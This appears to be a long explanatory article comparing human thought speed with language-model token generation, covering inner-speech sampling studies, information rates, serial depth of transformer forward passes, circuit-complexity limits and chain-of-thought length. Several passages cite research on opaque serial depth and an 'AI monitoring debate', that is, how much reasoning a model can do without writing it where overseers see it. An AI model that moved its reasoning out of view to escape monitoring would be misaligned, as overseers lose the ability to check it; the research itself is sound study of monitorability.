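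For most purposes, the task determines which row to use, such as composing for a finished text or speaking for a spoken answer. The rows for thinking and inner speech are the least reliable, and they depend on the assumption that human thought consists of words.

### How often people think in words

Psychologists have tried to find out how common inner speech is by interrupting people. In descriptive experience sampling, a method developed by Russell Hurlburt, a beeper goes off at random moments. Participants note what was in their mind just before the beep, and an interviewer later helps them describe it. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) gives the example of a woman who was straightening her hair while silently telling herself that this year could still be better.

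Inner speech is less common than many people expect. In a 2008 study by Heavey and Hurlburt, 30 students carried beepers through their daily lives, and inner speech occurred in about a quarter of the moments sampled. The share for individual students ranged from zero to three-quarters. The remaining samples contained experiences such as images, feelings, and thoughts without words or pictures.

Even reading often involves no inner speech. Brouwers and colleagues used beeps to interrupt 16 college students eight times each as they read short stories by Fitzgerald and Hemingway. Hurlburt (2018) reports that the students were silently speaking the text in only 3% of the samples, or about four cases. About a quarter of the samples contained words of some kind, including comments on the story and unrelated remarks, and mental images were frequent.

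Other scholars think that inner speech never stops. *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space* quotes the psychologist Bernard Baars, who wrote that it "goes on all the time", and Noam Chomsky, who said that it takes an incredible act of will not to talk to yourself. Both were describing their impressions. The beeper studies have more evidence, but they also depend on self-reports, and fleeting inner speech may be gone before anyone can describe it. Hurlburt stresses that he does not claim his method is adequate.

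People also seem to differ a lot in how much inner speech they have. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse on a test of verbal memory and had more trouble judging whether words rhyme. The paper proposed the name anendophasia for a complete lack of inner speech. A published commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the differences between the groups but disputes that they show anyone has no inner speech at all. Even if everyone has some inner speech, two people can do the same work with very different amounts of it, so a single word rate can't describe both.

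It is also unclear how to average such a rate. If someone talks silently at 160 words per minute for a quarter of the day, their average is 40 words per minute, and the model in the table becomes 112 times faster than their thinking. But they presumably also think during the rest of the day, without inner speech.

### Language and reasoning in the brain

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) summarises evidence from neuroscience suggesting that much reasoning does not need language. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to speak and understand language because of brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all during tasks like arithmetic and logic.

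This shows that people can reason without language, but not that they usually do. Lœvenbruck and colleagues describe work by the Soviet psychologist Sokolov, published in English in 1972, that recorded activity in the lips and tongue during silent tasks. The activity was intense when people solved difficult problems and less so when the task had become routine. Words may help people keep track of a problem even if the solution comes from nonverbal thought.

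Inner speech produces brain activity that a computer can decode. NINDS, the US government's institute for neurological research, describes an experiment in which four people with ALS or a stroke imagined speaking whole sentences. A computer decoded the words from activity in their motor cortex, with error rates of 14 to 33% for a vocabulary of 50 words. The researchers had asked the participants to imagine these sentences, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often people think that way unprompted.

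A rate in words per minute therefore describes only the part of thinking that people do in words. Text is an occasional by-product of a person's thinking, but it is the whole visible record of a language model's work. A ratio of their words per minute can be calculated correctly and still not show how their speeds of thinking compare.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) try to avoid counting words by measuring information instead. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

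Zheng and Meister give the example of a typist who writes 120 words per minute, which takes ten keystrokes per second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Another of their examples is a champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded, who can memorise a scrambled cube in about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits, and the champion takes in about 12 bits per second. They found similar rates in tasks ranging from memory contests to video games, even though the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

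The same calculation for a language model generating 100 tokens per second, at four characters per token and one bit per character, gives 400 bits per second, or 40 times the human figure. This is the typing comparison in different units, since the model's 4,800 five-character words per minute are also 40 times the typist's 120. Measuring in bits helps only for tasks such as the cube, where there are no words to count.

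Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Keeping one's balance or adjusting a grip requires constant, fast corrections that people are not aware of. This is a good objection to 10 bits per second as a figure for the whole brain, but a weaker one to using it for deliberate tasks, which are the ones people would hand to a language model.

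Even for deliberate tasks, the method still has a problem, because it counts only the information in the result. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits. If that takes three minutes of hard thought, the rate is about 0.03 bits per second. A player who makes the same move after one second scores 180 times higher, whether or not they thought about it.

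## How much computation lies behind one token and one moment of human thought

### The same work for every token

A chess player can spend one second or three minutes on a move, but a language model that answers without a chain of thought does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, easy or hard, because it runs the text through its layers once per token. Producing "Paris" after "The capital of France is" takes about as much computation as producing the first digits of 8,347 × 6,291.

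To generate one token, a language model performs roughly two FLOP for every weight it uses, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, uses all of its 175 billion weights for every token, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, or about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. It uses different weights for different tokens, but always the same number of them. The computation per token also rises with the length of the text, because the model compares each new token with the earlier ones, so a word on page 100 takes slightly more computation than one on page 1, even if it is an easier word.

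A person who is stuck for a word can pause to think, but a model usually has to generate more tokens, such as a chain of thought, to do more computation on a problem.

Some newer designs loosen this rule. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A looped transformer runs the text through some of its layers several times before producing each token. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. If the number of loops is fixed, every token still takes about the same amount of computation. A design that varies the number could give hard tokens more computation, which would be closer to a person pausing to think.

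### Counting the steps in one pass

Most operations in a forward pass happen at the same time, so their total number is a poor guide to how long a chain of reasoning the pass can contain. The length of that chain depends on the pass's serial depth, which is the longest sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

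In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind count the depth of whole models this way to learn how much a model can work out without writing anything down. They break the forward pass into operations on at most two numbers and look for the longest path from input to output.

The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies the function again, which takes four. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes three more steps and brings the depth to nine.

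For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the same method gives 4,490 steps for the version with a billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These are upper bounds, since someone might find a shorter way to compute the same function. They also assume the longest text each model accepts, though length has little effect. For the largest version, the number of steps is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so a text of 131,072 tokens adds only 340 steps.

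Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for ordinary transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 sequential steps. Doubling the width adds 400 steps, less than 5%, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. A wider model therefore does much more arithmetic per token in only slightly more sequential steps.

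Depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a chain of thought above 17,000 steps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) counted steps slightly differently in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* and got 21,235 for a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights.

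Mixture-of-experts models may be shallower than other models that use a similar number of weights per token. DeepMind's automatic calculator gave 4,096 steps for one that uses 11 billion weights per token, against 11,268 for the 12-billion Gemma 3. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and Gemma has 48, so the use of experts explains only part of the gap. Diffusion models may be deeper. DiffusionGemma can take up to 48 passes, usually 12 to 16, to refine a block of text, and each pass can start only after the previous one finishes.

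### A hundred steps in the brain

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made a similar count for the brain in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and people carry out complex acts such as recognising an object in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must complete these acts in fewer than about 100 sequential steps. Feldman and Ballard concluded that it does a great deal in parallel.

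A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated in more detail how many steps neurons can take when a person reacts to an event in 300 milliseconds. The commenter subtracted about 3.5 milliseconds for the optic nerve and 100 for the signal to reach a limb, assumed one step per millisecond for the rest, and arrived at 187 steps, although the subtraction leaves about 197. That rate is generous, and if each step takes 10 milliseconds, there is time for only about 20.

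This makes the brain look very shallow compared with the 11,662 steps for one token. At 100 tokens per second, a model as deep as the largest Gemma 3 would perform more than a million sequential steps every second, while neurons would perform a thousand at most.

But a step in DeepMind's count adds or multiplies two numbers, whereas a neuron combines signals from something like 1,000 others before it fires. A circuit that imitated the neuron in the crudest way would multiply each signal by a weight, add the products in pairs over ten rounds, and compare the sum with a threshold. That takes 12 steps, so 100 neural steps become 1,200, about a tenth of the depth of Gemma's forward pass.

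Even this may undercount what a neuron does. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed simulated neuron from the cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. By that measure, 100 neural steps correspond to 500 to 800 layers, several times as many as in a large language model. Half a second of brain activity can therefore be shallower or deeper than one forward pass, depending on the unit used to count.

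Both counts are also only upper limits on sequential work. A model that completes "The capital of France is" runs all its layers, but many of them may contribute almost nothing to the answer.

### What one forward pass cannot solve

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a firmer result about depth. Suppose there are five cups in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. Following the ball one swap at a time takes four steps and shows that it ends up in position 5.

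Anyone who can work in parallel can find the answer faster. They combine the first two swaps into a single rule, which moves the cup in position 1 to position 3. At the same time, they combine the last two into a rule that moves the cup in position 3 to position 5. A second round joins the two rules and gives the answer. In a full solution, each rule covers all five positions. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while a model's number of layers stays fixed.

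Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this is a general limit, because a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. The circuit is made of threshold gates, which compare the number of their inputs that are on with a set number. Longer inputs may require more gates, but not a longer path through them. Theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

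Tracking five cups through a list of swaps of any length probably lies outside TC⁰. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that it is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe to be larger. With four cups or fewer, a fixed depth is enough. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that a single pass can't solve in general:

- finding an exact solution to a system of linear equations
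- deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence
- checking whether a set of if-then rules is consistent
- planning a series of actions that reaches a goal

All of this depends on conjectures. Nobody has ruled out that fixed-depth circuits can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in a reasonable time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed the question as open in August 2026. If fixed-depth circuits can solve all these problems, the linear equations, the grammars and the if-then rules would come off the list.

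The proof also assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the text length. This assumption matters little, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) proves the same limit at precision far beyond practical use. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes them weaker still. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) shows that if the text is long enough, such a model can't count, or even tell whether a number of items is odd or even.

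*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit, without relying on any unproven conjecture, on models that, like ChatGPT, see only the earlier text at each position. Such a model with L layers can't reliably apply L lookup tables in sequence unless its width grows as a power of the text length. Extending this result to models that see the whole text at every position would be a breakthrough in circuit theory, because it would also prove limits for a class of circuits for which all known methods have failed.

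These theorems concern exact answers for inputs of every length, and they don't predict how often a model succeeds on short ones. If each round of the cup method took four layers, a model with 100 layers could run 25 rounds, enough for about 33 million swaps. So when a model fails to track the cups after 20 swaps, the cause is more likely what it learned in training than a lack of layers.

A small increase in depth can also overcome the limit. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide whether a route connects two points in a network, a problem that is probably out of reach at fixed depth. Getting the same result from width alone would require so much width that the model would be unusable. The theorems do not apply to a model that writes intermediate steps and reads them back, since it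 runs many passes in sequence.

### Recall and arithmetic in one pass

Experiments show how much of the available depth a model uses. One common test asks for a fact that depends on another fact, as in the question "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The question doesn't mention 86, so a model that must answer at once has to find the number internally and then use it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) calls an unstated intermediate answer like 86 a bridge entity, and it calls a question that requires k facts in a row a k-hop question.

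The simplest explanation is that models work through the facts in order. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which the model finds the bridge entity in its earlier layers and passes it to later ones, which look up the second fact. Each hop would then use up some of the model's layers.

*Layer-Order Inversion* casts doubt on such a neat division. A model could also have learned the combined relation without going through the bridge. Researchers can test this by looking for bridge entities in the model's intermediate results and noting the layer in which each one appears. The paper reports that the final answer sometimes becomes readable before the bridge does, which would be odd if the model always took the hops in order.

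A model can learn facts separately without being able to combine them. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested this on a single-layer toy model with a chain of facts linking a to b, b to c and c to d. Two of the four training sets contained only the single facts, either alone or with extra examples that linked b to itself and c to itself. Trained on either of these, the model learned the first and second hops but never connected a to d. The other two training sets included two-hop examples.

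Large models have improved quickly at this kind of recall. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested several of them, without chain of thought, on questions like the one about Tesla. GPT-4, from 2023, answered about 10% of the two-hop questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini's score fell to 34% with three hops, and every model scored close to chance with four. About ninety layers seem to be plenty for four lookups, so these failures probably reflect how models store facts more than the theoretical limits of depth.

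Greenblatt also tested mathematics in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. One of his datasets has 3,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each, such as this one, in which the division rounds down:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) ÷ 30) × −68))

The answer is 2,034. Five of the six operations have to happen in order, starting with −35 × 23. Only 77 − (−56) can run alongside the others. A person would normally write down the intermediate results, while the model had to produce the answer immediately.

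His other dataset contains 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from middle-school contests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% without a chain of thought, and 51% when Greenblatt repeated the problem several times or put filler, such as a row of numbers, before the answer. The filler gives the model more positions to compute at in parallel, but no more layers. Repeating the problem may also help because the model can reread the beginning after seeing the end. Either way, the result is an exception to the rule that a model must write out its reasoning to think longer.

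In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt estimated how long a person takes to solve math problems that a model has a 50% chance of solving without a chain of thought. For Opus 4.5, this was about 3.5 minutes. The figure is rough because the human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a strong high-school contestant would need. It still means that a few tokens can replace minutes of human work, far more than their share of the text would suggest.

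Newer models go further. When Astra came out in September 2026, Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, which could explain part of the improvement. But they say the cause is unclear, and better training could have the same effect.

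### What people do at a glance

People are also much better at some tasks than others when they have no time to think. In a 1996 experiment by Simon Thorpe and colleagues, volunteers who saw unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each could nearly always tell whether there was an animal in them. Their brain activity differed between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds, enough time for perhaps 15 neural steps of 10 milliseconds each.

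The same people could not multiply two three-digit numbers in that time. They can see at once that there are three dots on a page, but they have to count eleven. Tasks such as multiplying and counting need intermediate results, which people produce one after another, often with pencil and paper.

The tasks that are quick for models differ from those that are quick for people. Opus 4.5 can solve some competition problems without writing out its reasoning, though they take a good student minutes. But Gemini 3 Pro missed two-thirds of the three-hop questions, which someone who knew all three facts could probably answer in seconds. One forward pass therefore has no fixed equivalent in human time, and can correspond to a glance in one task and several minutes of work in another.

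Within a single task, layers and time may still be connected. Jennifer Hu, Michael Lepori and Michael Franke (2025) compared people with transformers in five studies covering language and images. They measured how a model's preferred answer changed from layer to layer, for example how late it settled on the right one. Adding these measures to the model's final output improved predictions of how people process the same items.

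Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in reading. They extracted word predictions from each layer of a model and compared them with different measurements of readers. Predictions from early layers best matched a fast response, the time readers first spent looking at a word. Predictions from later layers matched slower responses, such as a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears.

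Both studies suggest that models tend to need more layers for items that take people longer. But these are correlations across items, so they don't give a conversion from layers to milliseconds. The model also runs its remaining layers even when an early layer already contains the answer.

### The argument from clock speed

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare hardware speeds rather than thoughts and tokens. They write that transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. They argue that even if imitating one neural spike took 1,000 transistor operations, a machine could still run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain.

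Erdil rejected reasoning from a chip's clock speed in 2024, because nothing useful finishes in one tick of the clock. On an A100, reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Even the shortest matrix multiplication takes about 6,300 ticks, and generating a single token at 50 tokens per second takes 28 million.

A commenter answered that the interval between two spikes of a neuron isn't the time a useful thought takes either. Erdil agreed and said this was why nobody should use the comparison.

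The commenter still saw some merit in it, because a desktop processor turns about 1,000 watts into heat per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. Engineers who knew how to run the brain's computations on silicon could therefore put far more power into them and finish much sooner. This is a reasonable argument that future machines could think very fast, but it can't be used to estimate the speed of present models, because their forward passes don't carry out the brain's computations.

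### Counting FLOP instead

Erdil proposed comparing amounts of computation. He took an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about as much as an H100 chip, and put a forward pass of a leading model in early 2024 at 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP. Dividing one by the other gives

10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 1,000 tokens per second
10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = 10,000 tokens per second

A computer with the brain's capacity could thus generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, compared with the 50 that Erdil considered economical for a real model. By this measure the brain is 20 to 200 times faster. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they were much better at working in parallel.

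Very high token rates do not necessarily change that conclusion. The Taalas chip generates 17,000 tokens per second, but its model has only 8 billion weights. At two FLOP per weight per token, this comes to about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a quarter of Erdil's figure for the brain.

The estimate of the brain's computation is the least certain number in the calculation. In a 2020 review of the evidence, Joseph Carlsmith considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. With that range, Erdil's result runs from 10 to a million tokens per second, which is too wide to determine whether the model or the brain is ahead.

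The commenter who defended clock speeds had a more basic objection. For a chip, FLOP per second measures results a user can get, such as a million sums or products from two million numbers, whereas for a brain it measures the computation a computer would need to imitate the neurons. Even if the estimate of 10¹⁵ is right, another process might produce the same thoughts with much less computation. The commenter added that 50 tokens per second is about 18,000 lines of code per hour, easily 100 times what a developer writes, quality aside.

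Erdil accepted that a process needing less computation might exist but thought the amount used now still mattered. If better software later let a model as good as GPT-4 run on a tenth of the computation, it would still make sense to ask how much GPT-4 uses now, and he saw no reason to treat the brain differently. He also asked whether the commenter would object to counting FLOP on a chip that, like the brain, could run only one particular network. He thought the count would be informative there too, because a network's abilities depend closely on how much computation goes into training and running it.

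On the lines of code, he said the mistake was to ignore quality. A program can produce random tokens extremely fast, and better tokens take longer. GPT-4 was slower per token than GPT-3.5, yet he thought it fair to say that GPT-4 "thinks faster" when the task is difficult. He argued that the AIs of the time did not think faster than people once quality was taken into account, but he did not deny that AIs can.

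Erdil's reply is stronger as an argument against the token rate than as one for FLOP. Computation per token explains why a slower model can be better, which a ratio of words per minute doesn't show. But a person can't apply 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to any task they like. The brain needs several seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers, so its hypothetical 1,000 tokens per second don't predict how soon a person will finish a page of text or a proof. Erdil granted that differences in software make comparisons between brains and models hard to interpret.

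## How chain of thought changes what a token is worth

A chain of thought gives a model more forward passes before it answers, and each pass builds on everything the model has written so far. Generating these tokens is therefore part of solving the problem, which makes it more comparable to human thinking than to typing.

### How written results extend the computation

In the five-cup example, the ball starts under the first cup. With a chain of thought, a model can write "2" after the swap of positions 1 and 2. In the next pass, it reads that 2, applies the swap of positions 2 and 3, and writes "3". Two more passes produce "4" and "5". Each pass handles one swap, so the same model can follow a thousand swaps if it writes a thousand positions.

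Writing out intermediate results matters because results inside a transformer otherwise move only from lower layers to higher ones. Later tokens can use what layer 60 computed for an earlier token, but only in the layers above 60. Once the model writes a result as a token, that token enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can work on it. For the 100-layer model with about 8,600 sequential steps per pass, 1,000 tokens allow up to 8.6 million sequential steps.

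Each token passes on very little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while the model represents each position internally with thousands of numbers. A longer intermediate result, such as a large subtotal, takes several tokens.

### What a chain of a given length adds

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, define the loop like this:

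f⁰(X) = X

fᵏ⁺¹(X) = fᵏ(X) · T(fᵏ(X))

X is the input, T is the model and fᵏ(X) is the text after k steps. The dot means the new token is added to the end of the text, and the last token is the answer. Theorists ask which problems a model can solve if the number of steps can grow with the input length, n.

Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved the limit on a single pass, worked out what a model gains from different numbers of steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the model gains little. It stays within L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, which is fairly close to TC⁰. If the number of steps is proportional to n, the model can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one run through the input. Following the ball is such a task,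 because the machine only has to remember which of five positions the ball is in.

If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P, according to a summary of this research in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n. These include the problems with linear equations, grammars and if-then rules that a model probably can't solve in a single pass.

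The length of a chain also corresponds to running time. If a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can decide a problem in r steps, a transformer can decide it with a chain of about r tokens. A Turing machine may need about r² steps to imitate a chain of r tokens, because the transformer computes each new token from all the earlier ones.

Le and colleagues used these two facts to prove that even slightly longer chains can solve more problems. If r is a number of steps at least as large as the input length, there is always a problem that a model can solve in r^1.01 steps but not in r, and the same holds for any exponent above 1. Their proof adds filler to the input. Suppose an input of 1,000 symbols takes a million steps, which is the square of its length. If filler extends the input to 100,000 symbols, the same million steps are only its length to the power of 1.2.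 If n steps could always solve whatever n^1.2 steps can, repeating this trick would shorten much longer chains too, which would contradict a 1960s theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have much more time.

This result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, unlike the claim that a single pass can't follow the cups. But it shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The problems that need the extra steps could also be artificial. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention another simplification, that the chains in most of these theorems have a length fixed in advance. A real model ends its own chain and can write far more than the problem requires.

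### How far ahead a model plans

If a model already had the answer before it started its chain of thought, the chain would be a write-up, and generating it would be more like typing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks by training small add-on networks to predict the final answer from a model's internal state at each point in the chain.

In one task, the model has to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without a chain of thought, the models did little better than guessing. With one, they counted digit by digit, and the add-on network's predictions stayed near 50% until the last digit, when they rose above 90%. In another task, the model has to decide whether a route connects two points, and again the answer appeared in the internal state only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

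On easier tasks, the internal state contained a rough hint of the answer from the start, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching. They used signals from early in the chain to let Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, skip the rest of the chain in up to 16% of cases with almost no loss of accuracy.

So in tasks with many dependent steps, the model works out the answer as it writes, but the text is an incomplete record of that work. Andrea de Varda, who studies reasoning in people and models at MIT, points out in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that chains of thought often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is correct. He thinks the actual computation probably happens in an abstract form without language.

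### From typing time to working time

Steinhardt had two reservations about his own comparison of words per minute. First, language models think and write in the same tokens, and some of what they write, such as code or arguments with references, would take a person much longer to produce than ordinary text. The comparison understates the model's speed for that kind of output. Second, models are wordy, so each of their words accomplishes less than a person's. He expected that training could reduce this, but doubted that models would become as terse as the fragments in which people talk to themselves.

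No human word rate solves both problems, because people do much of their thinking without producing words. Their working time includes that thinking, so the useful comparison is between the hours a person needs for a task (T in the formula for the task speed-up) and the tokens a model generates for the same task (N).

### Reasoning length and human response times

De Varda and colleagues compared the two directly in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in 2025. They gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a chain of thought before they answer. There were seven tasks:

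- arithmetic in digits
- arithmetic in words
- syllogisms
- judging whether statements are consistent
- working out an order from pairwise comparisons
- judging causes in short stories
- the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one

According to MIT News, researchers measured people's response times to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's response time depends on its hardware.

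Problems that took people longer also took models more tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across the seven tasks. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both. The 0.97 correlation comes from only seven data points, and the 0.57 correlation accounts for about a third of the variation between problems within a task.

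Hu and Wang ran six of the tasks, all except ARC, on two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the correlation across tasks was about 0.89.

Even a perfect correlation would not provide an exchange rate between tokens and seconds. The following numbers are invented:

| Problem | Person's time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
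| Easy | 5 s | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Medium | 20 s | 400 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Hard | 80 s | 1,600 tokens | 4,000 tokens |

Hu and Wang took logarithms of times and token counts before correlating them. On that scale, the token counts of both models in the table correlate perfectly with the person's times. At 100 tokens per second, model A is five times as fast as the person on every problem. Model B takes twice as long as the person on the easy problem, the same time on the medium one and half as long on the hard one.

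Others doubt that the extra tokens help the model reach its answer. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and in one condition removed it entirely. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, although people took longer on the two-digit problems. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models learn from their training data that harder problems come with longer solutions, and imitate the pattern.

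Hu and Wang found a finer pattern when they compared harder and easier versions of arithmetic problems, for instance with and without carrying. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Like people, the larger model was more sensitive to carrying when the problems were in digits than when they were in words. This makes blind imitation less likely, but it doesn't explain why the model did nearly as well with no reasoning at all. On such tasks, the token count measures how much text the model generates, which can be much more than the problem needs.

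The relationship also depends on training. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to copy a reasoning model's chains of thought. The smaller models still wrote long chains, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

How closely token counts follow human response times also varies between tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) covers finding the best explanation for something. Longer questions take people longer to read, but GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still tracked human times after the analysis removed the effect of length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words that look like real ones. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more tokens for the items that took people longer, but there was no general correspondence across models. Perhaps people judge such words mostly by feel, with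 little step-by-step reasoning for a chain of thought to match.

### How many tokens a task takes

For models with a hidden chain of thought, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* uses the billed output token count, which covers both the reasoning and the answer.

Most of these tokens are reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) splits the cost of benchmark runs into input, reasoning and answer, and the median share for reasoning is 94.7%. If reasoning and answer tokens cost the same, a run with that share has at least 18 reasoning tokens for each answer token. Writing the answer takes very little of the total time in such a run.

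The number of tokens per task varies widely. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, an experiment on how the presentation of options affects a model's choices, GPT-5 used about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per decision at low effort. Each trial took one to 12 decisions, so GPT-5 used at most about 6,000 tokens per trial, less than a quarter of the 27,000 GPT-6 Astra used per task at its highest effort setting.

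Turning on reasoning can increase the number of tokens a model generates for the same question by a factor of ten or more. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) had models choose the components for a mechanical simulation. Reasoning improved their choices but raised the token count from several dozen to a few thousand. For some models, the response took more than ten times as long.

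The effect of the effort setting depends on the model. In Hu and Wang's arithmetic problems, the GPT-OSS models wrote almost the same number of tokens at low and high effort, and Hu and Wang concluded that the setting acts as an upper limit. But in the experiment on nudges, GPT-5's low setting cost nearly 30 times as much as its minimal one, and its medium setting more than 100 times as much. *The Reasoning Tax* reports that on a test of graduate-level science questions, reasoning made up 76.7% of GPT-5.5's tokens at the second-highest setting and 85.5% at the highest, or roughly three and six reasoning tokens per answer token. Such increases often brought only small gains in accuracy.

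Some reasoning is unnecessary. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making a small reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" shortened its responses by about 1,000 tokens, with minimal loss of accuracy.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested a model that skipped its reasoning and wrote several answers instead. On MiniF2F, a set of mathematical statements to prove, this used 190,000 tokens in total instead of 744,000 and took less than a sixth of the time. Accuracy rose from 35% to 36%. The method needs a program that can check the answers, so it would not work for an essay.

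A long chain can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. *How AI agents search* examined models that look up information to answer questions. For most of them, correct answers came with shorter and less repetitive search records than wrong ones, although the differences were generally small. A model that is stuck may keep generating at full speed without getting closer to the answer.

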